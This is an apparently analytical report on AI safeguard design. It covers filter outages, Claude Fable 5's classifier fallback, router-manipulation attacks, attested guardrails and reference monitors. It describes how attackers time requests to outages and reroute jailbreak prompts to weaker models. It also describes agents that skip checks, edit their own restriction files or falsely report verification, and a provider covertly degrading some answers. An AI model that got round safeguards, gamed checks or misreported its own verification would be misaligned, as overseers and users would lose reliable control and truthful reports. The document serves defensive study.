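The result changes sharply if someone can time harmful requests to outages. If *s* is the share of harmful requests that arrive while the filter is down, failing open lets through *H* · *s* of them. That is 10 a day when *s* is 10% and all 100 when *s* is 100%, which is a thousand times as many as with random outages. Failing closed still refuses about 1,000 harmless requests a day, so when *s* is 100% it refuses only ten for each harmful one it stops.

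To do this, an attacker must be able to tell that the filter is down. People using a finished product don't normally see Azure's error object, but a customer with direct access to the API would. This error object, which lets developers protect their users, could therefore also help a customer who wants to misuse the model.

An attacker who can cause an outage doesn't have to wait for one, which was Langley's objection to soft-fail revocation checks. Suppose someone takes the filter down for one hour and all of the day's 100 harmful requests arrive during that hour. Failing open lets them all through, while failing closed refuses about 42,000 harmless requests, one twenty-fourth of the daily total.

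| Invented scenario | Harmful requests let through by failing open | Harmless requests refused by failing closed |
|---|---|---|
| Random outages affecting 0.1% of requests | 0.1 a day | About 1,000 a day |
| The same outages, with every harmful request timed to them | 100 a day | About 1,000 a day |
| A deliberate one-hour outage, with every harmful request sent during it | 100 | About 42,000 |

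The last row seems to favour failing open, since failing closed refuses more than 400 harmless requests for each harmful one. But the choice also affects whether anyone has a reason to cause an outage. If the service fails closed, an attacker who wants harmful answers gains nothing by taking the filter down, but someone who only wants to disrupt the service can do so by attacking the filter.

Neither Microsoft's documentation nor henry_coding101's post shows that anyone has caused an outage of Azure's filter or timed requests to one. The figures count unfiltered requests, not harmful answers. The model's safety training should make it refuse some of these requests, and Microsoft's misuse monitoring might detect others later. If those layers work well, failing open is less dangerous than the table suggests, though an attacker who knew when the filter was down could concentrate on requests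 the model tends to answer.

Failing closed may also be less disruptive than the table suggests. A client that receives an unfiltered answer could discard it, wait a few seconds and send the request again. In a short outage, most harmless requests would then succeed after a delay, and no unfiltered answer would reach a user. Retrying would not help in a nine-hour outage, and the customer would still have to choose between unfiltered answers and no answers.

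## Claude Fable 5 and model routers: requests moved to another model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Classifiers screen every request to it, and when they flag one, a less capable model from Anthropic's Opus series may answer instead. Anthropic calls this fallback. Other services use a router, a component that chooses which of several models answers each request, mainly to save money. Both fallback and routing can give users a weaker model than they expected, but whether the switch is dangerous depends on what the weaker model can do and how well it is protected.

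### What Fable's classifiers block

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations. Anthropic warned at launch that people could use the model's cybersecurity skills to cause serious damage if it had no safeguards. Fable 5 therefore has classifiers that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). Mythos 5 has the same capabilities without these classifiers, according to Anthropic's developer documentation, so the classifiers are the main difference between the public product and the restricted one.

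The classifiers also deliberately block many requests that are probably benign, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". A minor jailbreak (a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards) will probably unlock something in this margin rather than something dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. A block therefore doesn't show that the user asked for anything dangerous, or even typed the text that caused it.

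### What the API returns

Developers use Fable through the API. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, in its November 2026 version, describes what happens to a flagged request:

1. A classifier declines the request, either before Fable writes anything or partway through its answer.
2. If the developer did not ask for a fallback on that call, the API returns a refusal. The status code is 200, for success, and the `stop_reason` field contains "refusal". Another field usually names the policy area, such as cybersecurity.
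3. If the developer did ask for a fallback, the API sends the request to another model. Developers can let Anthropic choose the model for each policy area, or they can name up to three models for the API to try in order.
4. If the fallback model is overloaded or over its usage limit, the API doesn't try it. The developer gets the refusal, with the name of a model to try directly.
5. If every model declines, the developer gets the last model's refusal.

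Some refusals always stand. For instance, Anthropic recommends no fallback model for requests to reproduce Fable's internal reasoning, which can help with distillation.

This design fails closed when the fallback can't run. That makes it less reliable for developers, because when the fallback model is busy, requests it would have answered are refused. Anthropic advises developers to make sure their usage limits on the fallback model are high enough to cover the refusals they expect.

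The developer has to request the fallback on every call. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a launch-day guide, warned that retry buttons and "regenerate" features often build their own requests and can leave the option out. Subagents, the helper programs that an AI agent starts for part of a task, can leave it out too. Because Fable's classifier isn't optional for developers, forgetting the fallback only leaves the user without an answer, whereas forgetting Azure's error check could show users unfiltered text.

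Because refusals return a success code, a company that watches for failed requests won't notice them, so Anthropic advises counting them separately. If the classifier stops an answer halfway, a client that ignores the stop reason could present the fragment as a complete answer. Anthropic tells developers to discard the fragment when the request ends in a refusal, but if the response was streamed, the user may already have read part of it.

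Only a classifier's decision starts a fallback. If Fable is overloaded or the server has a fault, the API returns an error and doesn't switch models. An attacker who overloaded Fable would interrupt its users but wouldn't move their requests to Opus. In contrast, the POODLE attacker could make browsers fall back by causing failures.

### Switching by default in the apps

In Anthropic's own apps, including Claude on the web and the coding tool Claude Code, switching is on by default. When a classifier blocks a request, the app runs it again on an Opus model, displays a notice and labels the answer with that model's name. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses, and the user can edit the message or send it to another model.

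The different defaults make sense because a person in a chat can read the notice and decide whether Opus is good enough, while a developer may have tested a program only with Fable and not want another model's answers in it. But Anthropic's notice reaches only people who use its apps. A developer who requests fallback through the API learns about each switch, but can pass on Opus's answers without telling customers.

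### How a client learns which model answered

The API gives a client several signs of a switch:

| Sign in the response | The turn on which a classifier blocks Fable | A later turn that goes straight to Opus |
|---|---|---|
| The `model` field | Names Opus, except at the start of a stream that switches midway | Names Opus |
| The fallback block | Present | Absent |
| The usage record (`usage.iterations`) | Lists Fable's attempt and marks Opus as the fallback | Marks Opus as the fallback |

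The fallback block marks the point in an answer where one model's output ends and another's begins. Later turns lack it because of what Anthropic calls sticky routing. For about an hour after a fallback, the API keeps a record of which model served the conversation. If the next request also allows fallback, the API normally sends it straight to that model, because the flagged text is still in the conversation and Fable's classifiers would probably block it again. Fable doesn't run on that turn, so there is no handover to mark.

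If a classifier blocks Fable on the third turn of a ten-turn conversation, Opus answers that turn and, through sticky routing, the remaining seven. A client that counts fallback blocks would find only one, although Opus wrote eight of the ten answers.

The usage record, which is kept for billing, is more reliable because it lists every model that ran. But it still marks Opus as the fallback when Opus runs and also declines, so a client must also check that the response isn't a refusal.

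The `model` field can mislead a client during streaming. If the classifier blocks Fable midway, Opus continues from Fable's unfinished text, so the answer comes from both models, but the `model` field sent at the start of the stream is still Fable's. Without streaming, the API discards Fable's partial text and Opus starts again.

Anthropic has made some switches easier to see since the launch. In June, according to Bricken and colleagues, when Fable's classifiers blocked a response before it produced any output, the stream started with Opus's answer and contained no fallback marker. By November, these streams started with the marker.

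*Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Fable 5 scored four points above Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with fallback to Opus 4.8 turned on. The score is for the two models combined, so it is a fair guide to what customers get, but Fable alone might have done better on any questions that Opus answered.

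The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes a testing tool that supports these fallbacks. If no model accepts a request, the tool reports the stop reason as "content_filter", while Anthropic's API uses "refusal". A script that checked the tool's stop reasons for "refusal" would miss every refusal, much as a client could miss Azure's error by checking the wrong field.

### The dispute over invisible safeguards

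At launch, Fable had another safeguard for requests that could help develop frontier AI models, such as work on training infrastructure. Fable would still answer these requests without switching models, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answers less effective without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed this in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a document about its safety.

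Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, as quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). The company defended the restriction as a way to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms of use.

AI researchers objected within hours. Many argued that a tool should either do what its user asks or tell the user that it won't. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden restriction "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging other people's. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolies.

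Anthropic reversed the policy on June 10, the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). The company said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests about cybersecurity and biology already did, and that the API would return a reason.

Howard's objection also applies to visible limits, and the reversal did not resolve it. Anthropic still blocks a narrow set of frontier AI tasks on Fable, including work on distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design.

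#### The case for hiding a safeguard

Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the safeguard. In a statement that Willison reproduced, it argued that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that this takes time. In the rest of the statement, which the blogger thezvi quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives. Making the safeguard visible would mean flagging more harmless requests while Anthropic improved the classifiers.

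This is a reasonable technical argument. An attacker who gets a refusal knows that the prompt failed and can try another, but learns much less if users can't tell that a safeguard has acted. Some companies restrict access to their watermark detectors for the same reason.

But the people whom the classifier flagged by mistake wouldn't have known either, and a low error rate would only have reduced their number. An engineer who received deliberately poor code might have spent days looking for a fault in the rest of the project, and would have had no reason to appeal. An outside researcher testing Fable on AI development could have measured the weakened version and published the result as Fable's real ability.

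In Bhargavan and colleagues' terms, the user and the provider would have completed a session in a weaker mode than the user requested. No outsider interfered, and the user had no record to compare with Anthropic's. A visible fallback is still a weaker mode, but the user knows about it and can go elsewhere.

Anthropic has since also discouraged probing by charging for some blocked requests. At launch, requests were free if a classifier blocked them before any output. Anthropic now bills for such requests if they concern biology, frontier AI development or the extraction of Fable's reasoning, where it measured low volumes of false positives as of September 2026. Blocked cybersecurity requests remain free unless output has started. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked 400-token request would cost less than half a cent, so the charge mainly affects people who send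 very many requests or very long ones.

### How often the classifiers flag harmless requests

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts sessions, which can contain many requests, and it includes requests that Anthropic meant to block, so it is not a false-positive rate. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of being blocked, a 5% session rate would mean that the classifiers blocked about one request in 390. In practice, blocks are probably much more frequent for people who work in security or biology.

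In its assessment of Fable 5.1, a later version, Anthropic defined false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". If a vaccine researcher's legitimate question about a virus falls in a category Anthropic means to block, blocking it would therefore not count as a false positive.

The rate has both risen and fallen since June. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationalities. Before Fable returned on July 1, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

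Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked and later relaxed the restriction. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Users could now ask Fable about lab results or symptoms, but professional questions in areas such as virology and toxicology still went to Opus.

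According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. In *Claude Fable 5.1*, AWS warned customers that refusal rates were "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models and advised them to treat refusals as a normal kind of response. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) describes Fable 5.2 as having strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations that do beneficial work in these fields can apply to use Mythos instead.

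### If the classifier itself is down

Anthropic's documentation on refusals covers what happens when Fable or the fallback model is overloaded, but not what happens when a classifier can't run. It is unclear whether a request would then wait, fail or reach Fable unscreened. By contrast, Microsoft documents that Azure's filter fails open.

Whether the service fails open or closed when its classifiers are unavailable matters more for Fable than for most models, because without them the public would have something close to Mythos 5, protected mainly by its safety training. If the service fails open and Anthropic said so publicly, attackers would know to watch for outages. If it fails closed, Anthropic would have less reason to keep the rule private, but its silence isn't good evidence either way.

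Another layer might detect misuse later. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in which Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. On Fable 5, the monitor flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That false-positive rate doesn't apply to the classifiers that block requests. Because the assessment follows the answer, it can help Anthropic find and investigate an attacker but can't keep the attacker from getting the answer.

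### Routers send easy questions to cheaper models

A router usually decides before any model has answered. Many routers choose between an expensive "strong" model and a cheap "weak" one. In a common design, the router estimates the probability that the strong model would give the better answer to a question *q*, and compares it with a threshold *α* that the operator sets:

- if *P*(strong wins | *q*) ≥ *α*, the strong model answers
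- otherwise, the weak model answers

Raising *α* saves money by sending more questions to the weak model. Commercial routing services advertise large savings, and *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) cites one case of up to 98%.

This rule measures a question's difficulty but not its danger. A harmful question in simple words can look easy and go to the weak model, even if that model is much less likely to refuse. Fable's classifiers, by contrast, move a request only when it looks dangerous.

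In 2025, Adversa AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, claimed that simple wording could make the router in OpenAI's GPT-5 send a harmful request to a cheaper model with weaker safeguards, which would then answer it. Adversa has a commercial interest in such findings. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the claim as an example but does not test GPT-5. It also notes that users have difficulty telling when a router has picked a worse model, which makes a claim like Adversa's hard to check from outside.

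### Experiments on router manipulation

The academic evidence is stronger, although it concerns other routers. Shafran and colleagues showed that an attacker can find a short piece of text that makes a router send almost any question it is added to to the strong model. The attack worked on open-source and commercial routers, even when the attacker didn't know how the router worked, and it did not reduce the quality of the answers. Instructing the router to treat a question as complex did not work well.

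This attack moves questions to the better model, so it threatens the operator's budget more than safety. A customer could use it to get expensive answers at a low price, or a rival could run up the operator's bill. Shafran and colleagues left open whether similar attacks could help people get past safeguards.

*RerouteGuard* tested that possibility with four open-source routers, which chose between a strong model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a weak one, Mixtral 8x7B, an older open-weight model. The 250 test prompts were 50 harmful questions in five forms each, four of which used known jailbreak methods. A separate classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. The researchers set each router's threshold so that about half of the prompts went to each model before any attack.

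The table gives the most successful attack on each router. The second column is the share of prompts that would have gone to GPT-4o but went to Mixtral because of the attack.

| How the router judges a question | Prompts moved to the weak model | Harmful answers before the attack | Harmful answers after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small text classifier | 23% | 45.2% | 52.4% |
| A learned score for each pair of model and question | 92% | 42.8% | 73.4% |
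| Similarity to past questions | 45% | 45.2% | 58.9% |
| A small language model | 36% | 40.4% | 50.8% |

The routers differed greatly. Three of these four attacks needed the router's scores, which users of a finished product normally can't see. The best result without that access was still 63%, against the router that scores pairs of models and questions.

Moving harmful prompts to the weak model was generally harder than moving ordinary questions to the strong one. On a set of school maths problems, attacks that used the router's scores moved between 86% and 99% of eligible questions to the strong model. Strange added text tends to make a question look more complicated, which pushes it towards the strong model, so some attempts to reach the weak model backfired.

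#### How much of the harm comes from the attack

The figures before the attack are just as important. On its own, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts and Mixtral to 76.0%. If a share *w* of the prompts goes to Mixtral, and the router's choice has nothing to do with which prompts succeed, the expected share of harmful answers is

*w* · 76.0% + (1 − *w*) · 10.4%.

With *w* at one half, the formula gives 43.2%, close to the results for all four routers without an attack. In the most successful attack, 96.2% of the prompts went to Mixtral. The formula gives 73.5% for that share, and the measured value was 73.4%.

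The attack therefore worked almost entirely by changing which model answered. The formula also shows that ordinary routing increased harmful answers about as much as the best attack did. Replacing GPT-4o with this pair of models would have raised the rate of harmful answers from about 10% to 43% with nobody manipulating the router, and the attack added another 30 percentage points.

These exact numbers won't apply to current products, because the models are old, the gap between them is unusually wide, and an operator could send fewer than half of such prompts to the weak model. But any router that doesn't check whether a prompt is dangerous will have the same problem if its cheapest model refuses much less often than its best one.

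### Defences for routers

One defence is to flag text with high "perplexity", a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Many of the added passages are gibberish, so they score high. Shafran and colleagues found that this filter caught their basic attack, but that an attacker could produce more natural text that still worked. They also discuss looking for users whose questions reach the strong model unusually often. This could expose someone who wants expensive answers cheaply, but it would be less useful against someone trying to reach the weak model, because a large share of ordinary traffic goes there anyway.

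*RerouteGuard* proposes a detector that runs before the router. The researchers trained it on pairs of questions to recognise whether both were normal, both were manipulated, or there was one of each. It compares each new question with several normal ones and blocks it if most comparisons indicate manipulation. They report detecting more than 99% of existing attacks, with an average false-positive rate below 2.5%.

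That detection rate is high, but it was measured on known attacks. Attackers adapted to the perplexity filter and might adapt to this detector too. A false-positive rate of 2.5% would also block 25,000 of every million harmless questions, which is a lot for a component meant to save money. The router works without the detector, so an operator could switch the detector off after complaints, or let questions through when it fails.

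The detector also doesn't address the larger problem. A harmful question with nothing added to manipulate the router should pass the detector, and if the router rates the question as easy, the weak model will answer it.

Operators can deal with both problems by making safety depend less on which model answers. They could run the same input and output classifiers for every model, or remove any model that refuses too few harmful requests. Either measure reduces the savings. *RerouteGuard* notes that a system with several models is only as secure as the weakest one. Wagner and Schneier made the same point about connections that still allowed export-grade encryption.

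### When a switch to a weaker model is safe

A less capable model can be safer even if it refuses less often, because its answers may be less useful to an attacker. Let *a* be the chance that a model answers a harmful request and *d* the damage its answer makes possible. Moving the request from a strong model to a weak one reduces the expected damage only if

*a*<sub>weak</sub> · *d*<sub>weak</sub> < *a*<sub>strong</sub> · *d*<sub>strong</sub>.

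In the *RerouteGuard* experiment, Mixtral was about seven times as likely as GPT-4o to give a harmful answer (76.0 / 10.4 ≈ 7.3). Moving a request from GPT-4o to Mixtral would therefore reduce the damage only if Mixtral's answers were less than about a seventh as useful to an attacker. That might be true for difficult laboratory work, but it is unlikely for an abusive message, which both models can write well.

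Fable's fallback is easier to make safe because it runs only after the classifier has stopped Fable from answering. Without the fallback, the user would get a refusal, and anyone can send the same request to Opus directly. The fallback therefore gives an attacker almost nothing new, provided that Opus has safeguards suited to its own abilities.

The danger from routers is similarly limited, because a person who only wants harmful text can run an open-weight model like Mixtral and has no need to trick a router. Manipulating a router is more worrying when the weak model is part of a product that gives it access to private data or lets it take actions.

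Capabilities also differ by task, as the Amazon report showed. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 and several other models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. For that task, *d* was about the same for Fable and Opus 4.8, so moving the request to Opus would reduce the danger only if Opus was more likely to refuse. Anthropic described the task as routine defensive work, which would make the danger small with either model.

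Anthropic adjusts the safeguards for each model and subject, according to its documentation and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*:

| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | High-risk biology | Frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 5 | Falls back to an Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 5 | Falls back to Opus 5 |
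| Opus 5 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | No fallback; safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's | No fallback |

Opus 5 can answer biology questions that Fable can't because Anthropic judges Opus 5 less capable of the long research projects that could create serious risks. Opus 5.5 is more capable than Opus 5 in biology, so it has classifiers similar to Fable's. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the only permitted fallback models for requests blocked on Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

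This approach depends on Anthropic measuring each model's abilities correctly. If Anthropic underestimated Opus 5's ability in biology, the fallback would send the most worrying biology requests to a model that lacked the necessary classifiers. Router operators have a similar problem whenever they add a cheaper model, and testing answer quality and price won't reveal it.

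## AI agents: proving that a guardrail ran

People who use a product built on Claude or another model usually can't check which model answered them or which safeguards the developer runs. This matters especially for agents, because they take actions as well as answer questions. A developer may advertise a guardrail (a check on what the agent reads, does or writes), but users see only the agent's answers.

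Sahara AI's project page *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It* gives the fictional example of an investment assistant whose maker advertises fact-checked answers but has switched off the fact-checker and told the model to promote the company's own stock. A user who asks about the stock gets a confident recommendation to buy. Users can't tell this assistant from one that does check its facts, which is a problem for honest developers too. Publishing the whole agent would let people check it, but developers want to keep their instructions to the model secret.

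### How the proof works

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, proposed a way to prove, without revealing the rest of the agent, that a public guardrail checked an answer. They use a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from all other software. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) explains that this includes the operating system and the cloud company's management software. The hardware platform can also issue an attestation, signed evidence that a particular program ran.

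The process goes like this:

1. The developer puts the guardrail in a "wrapper", a public program that passes the agent's inputs, answers and tool calls through the guardrail. A tool call is a request to do something, such as search the web.
2. The developer loads the wrapper into an enclave, and the platform records a hash of it, called the measurement.
3. The developer adds the private agent, which the measurement does not cover.
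4. A user sends an input *x*, and the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail to produce a response *r*.
5. The wrapper hashes *x* and *r*, and the platform signs a document containing this hash and the measurement.

In simplified form:

*m* = hash(wrapper)

*d* = hash(*x*, *r*)

*attestation* = sign(platform's key, *m* and *d*)

The user checks that the signature belongs to the platform (Amazon's cloud service AWS in the prototype), then compares *m* with the value expected for the public wrapper and *d* with a hash of the conversation. If all three checks pass, the public wrapper produced the response.

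Anyone can calculate the expected value of *m* by building the wrapper from its source code, but a user who copies the value from the developer's website learns only that the developer ran the program it claimed to run. Someone still has to read the code to confirm that it contains the guardrail.

A developer could also sign a statement that the guardrail ran, which requires no special hardware. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes several systems for such "receipts", including one in which the agent's own platform holds the signing key. A developer's signature is weaker evidence, because a dishonest developer can sign a false statement. *CATP* (2026), which presents a receipt system for agents that run on a user's own machine, acknowledges that its receipts can't independently prove that the host is honest.

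### Tests and overhead

Jin and colleagues built a prototype with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and deployed it as a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram. Verification detected the simulated tampering in all 10 trials that changed the guardrail's code, all 100 that changed the attestation, and all 100 that changed the response. These results mainly confirm that the researchers implemented the cryptography correctly, since any such change produces a different hash or an invalid signature. They did not test whether the guardrail itself could be fooled.

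The two guardrails used to measure the delay were Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web.

| Task | Ordinary server | Enclave | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3's check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Writing the answer, harmful-content test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki's check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Writing the answer, factual test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

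Producing an attestation took another 0.1 seconds, and verifying it took 5 milliseconds. Response times varied a lot between runs, so the percentages are rough. With Loki, most of the wait came from the guardrail itself, which took about 16 seconds even without an enclave.

The enclave needed a larger server, at $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104. That is 18.5 times as much and comes to about $138 for a 30-day month. Most businesses could afford that, but a hobbyist running a free bot might not want to pay it.

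### What a valid proof leaves open

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety, because the guardrail can still make mistakes. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of unsafe texts, and 41% of the texts it flagged were safe. Loki caught 81% of false answers but flagged 39% of true ones.

Llama Guard's error rates imply that about 22% of the test texts were unsafe, compared with 13% of those it passed. Knowing that the guardrail had run and passed a text would therefore have lowered the chance that the text was unsafe, but a user who read "guardrail verified" as "safe" would still have been wrong about one time in eight.

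The guardrail has to be public so that users know what *m* stands for. A malicious developer can therefore study it and design an agent whose misleading answers get past it, rather than relying on chance errors. The attestation would still be valid. Jin and colleagues suggest that users demand guardrails that the research community has tested and recommends, because few users could judge one themselves.

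The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes an approach that could keep the code private. A language model inspects the code inside an enclave, and the attestation ties the model's report to a hash of that code. Users would have to trust the model's judgement.

The agent must also not be able to bypass the guardrail inside the enclave. The platform measures the wrapper before the developer adds the agent, so *m* would be the same for a harmless agent and for one that could bypass the guardrail by running its own commands. Jin and colleagues propose letting developers add only text instructions, not code. A developer with private tools would then have to publish them as part of the wrapper or run them elsewhere.

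#### Models outside the enclave

In the harmful-content test, the agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and the wrapper called Llama Guard 3, both over the internet, so neither model ran inside the prototype's enclave. The attestation therefore shows how the wrapper called these services and used their replies, but not which models the services ran. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) cites audits that found that some resellers of model access misdescribed which model customers were getting.

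If the classifier is unreachable, the wrapper's code determines whether the answer goes out anyway, as it does with Azure's filter. A wrapper that fails open would still produce valid attestations, so anyone reviewing its code should check how it handles this case.

Model providers could close part of the gap by running the models in enclaves too. But *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes this as infeasible for most large services because it would require changing the systems that serve their models. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither Amazon's Bedrock nor Google's Vertex AI offered enclave-protected answers through its API, although both companies sell enclaves for other programs.

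*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) puts the model itself inside an enclave, which runs a safety test on it and publishes the attested score. When users later talk to the model, a second enclave checks that its hash matches the tested version and aborts if it does not, so the system fails closed. This system proves that the model once got a certain score, whereas Jin and colleagues' system proves that a guardrail checked a particular answer.

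Running the model in the enclave was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype used ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens per second and $0.12 on a graphics processor. They expect graphics processors with enclave support to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. *AgenTEE* (Haddadi, 2026) reports less than 5.15% overhead for a system that isolates both the agent and its model on hardware designed for phones and other small devices.

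Mathematical proofs could replace the trusted hardware, but they are even slower. *From Models to Services* (2026) cites a method that takes up to 15 minutes per proof for models of up to 13 billion parameters. A customer can also compare a service's answers statistically with those of the genuine model. One such test detected a range of changes with a median success rate of 77.4%, but it requires a copy of the genuine model, so it can't verify closed models like GPT-5.1.

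Enclaves have had security flaws. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks and note that verifiers can reject a vulnerable version because the measurement covers the enclave's basic software. As with revoked certificates, this helps only if verifiers keep their lists up to date.

### If no proof arrives

The Telegram bot answers questions whether or not anyone asks for an attestation. A user without an attestation has nothing to verify, as with a picture that has lost its C2PA manifest. The developer may have skipped the guardrail, or may just not have paid for an enclave. A dishonest developer can omit the attestation instead of forging one, so it protects only people who refuse to rely on answers without it.

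Proof that the guardrail checked one answer is also no evidence that it checked any other. If one customer insists on attestations and a hundred don't, the hundred can't infer from that customer's proofs that the guardrail checked their own answers.

*Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) makes the recipient's requirements explicit. A recipient with policy *P* accepts a bundle of evidence *B* only if *B* passes every check that *P* requires:

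Accept<sub>*P*</sub>(*B*) = 1 if and only if φ(*B*) = 1 for every required check φ.

If *P* doesn't require proof that a guardrail ran, the recipient accepts bundles without it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a gate that checks models and data entering a company's systems and verifies their signed origin records "when present". A separate policy allows, quarantines or blocks each item. The gate protects the company against missing records only if that policy counts a missing record against the item.

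Few individuals will check hashes before reading a chatbot's answer, but a company that buys an agent could have its software check them automatically and write the requirement into the contract. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance* builds this kind of check into a service that forwards requests to different AI models. The customer states which models and fallbacks are acceptable, and a program in an enclave uses only options that both the customer and the operator allow. The customer then gets a signed record of what happened, much as TLS 1.3 lets a browser confirm that the server received its full offer. If the record is missing, the customer's software can reject the answer.

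### When the model can leave out a layer

Some agents let the model, as well as the developer, omit a safeguard. The Telegram bot does this with the attestation, which users can request and the model can also offer when a question seems important. If the model never offered one, fewer users would get proofs, but the guardrail would still run, because every message to or from the model passes through the wrapper.

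A model can cause a safeguard itself to drop out under any of these conditions:

- **The model decides whether to call the check.** A developer may instruct an agent to run a safety check before sending an email. Like the "prompt-only" constraints that Weng and colleagues found, this check depends on the model following an instruction, which it may forget during a long task or judge unnecessary.
- **The model can write the check's configuration.** An agent with permission to edit files may be able to edit the file that lists its own restrictions. This doesn't require bad intent, since an agent trying to finish a task may treat a restriction as one more fault to fix.
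- **The model supplies the report that the check relies on.** If a check asks the model whether an action is risky, a wrong answer has the same effect as skipping the check.

In a sample conversation with the Telegram bot, the agent's message includes a summary with the line "tee_verified: true". A model can write that line whether or not it is true, but a reader could easily mistake it for evidence. The wrapper, not the model, attaches the signed document, so users should check the document and ignore the summary.

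Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it had found the model working around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions from internal use.

### Moving the check out of the model's reach

Developers can remove all three conditions with a "reference monitor", a separate program that every tool call has to pass through. The idea dates from 1972. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes how it works for agents. When the agent proposes a tool call *t* while the system is in state *s*, the monitor pauses the call and calculates the state that would result:

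*s*′ = Δ(*s*, *t*)

If the policy allows *s*′, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, the monitor blocks it and returns the reason to the agent, so the agent can try something else. For example, if the policy forbids emailing outsiders after reading a confidential file, the monitor allows an email to a supplier before the agent opens such a file but blocks the same email afterward.

The model can't skip this check, because the program runs it on every call. Anthropic gives the same reason for "hooks" in its coding tool Claude Code, which run a developer's commands at fixed points "rather than relying on the LLM to choose to run them". The model must not be able to change the rules either. In *Agenra* (2026), an agent may request actions but can't alter the policy or issue approvals, and the developer has to protect the monitor from modification. The monitor also examines the call itself rather than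 the model's description of it.

In an example from *Trident* (2026), an agent has to pay a caterer. The policy allows one payment, to the account listed in the company's vendor records. An attacker's email gives a different account number. Even if the model tries to pay that account, the monitor blocks the payment because the number came from untrusted text. The attacker could not influence the policy because it was set before the agent read the email.

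An outside monitor can allow harmful actions that its rules permit. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested one with an agent that manages files. The monitor rejected all 750 forged or otherwise invalid authorisation records, and the agent deleted no file outside its permitted area in 1,350 trials. But in 31 of 42 attempts to misuse the agent's legitimate permissions, the agent deleted files inside that area. *Agenra* likewise points out that a monitor can't enforce a rule nobody wrote and will approve a wrong address supplied by a trusted directory. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that plan industrial maintenance, addresses some errors of this kind by rejecting values that are physically implausible for the machine.

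#### The cost in speed and flexibility

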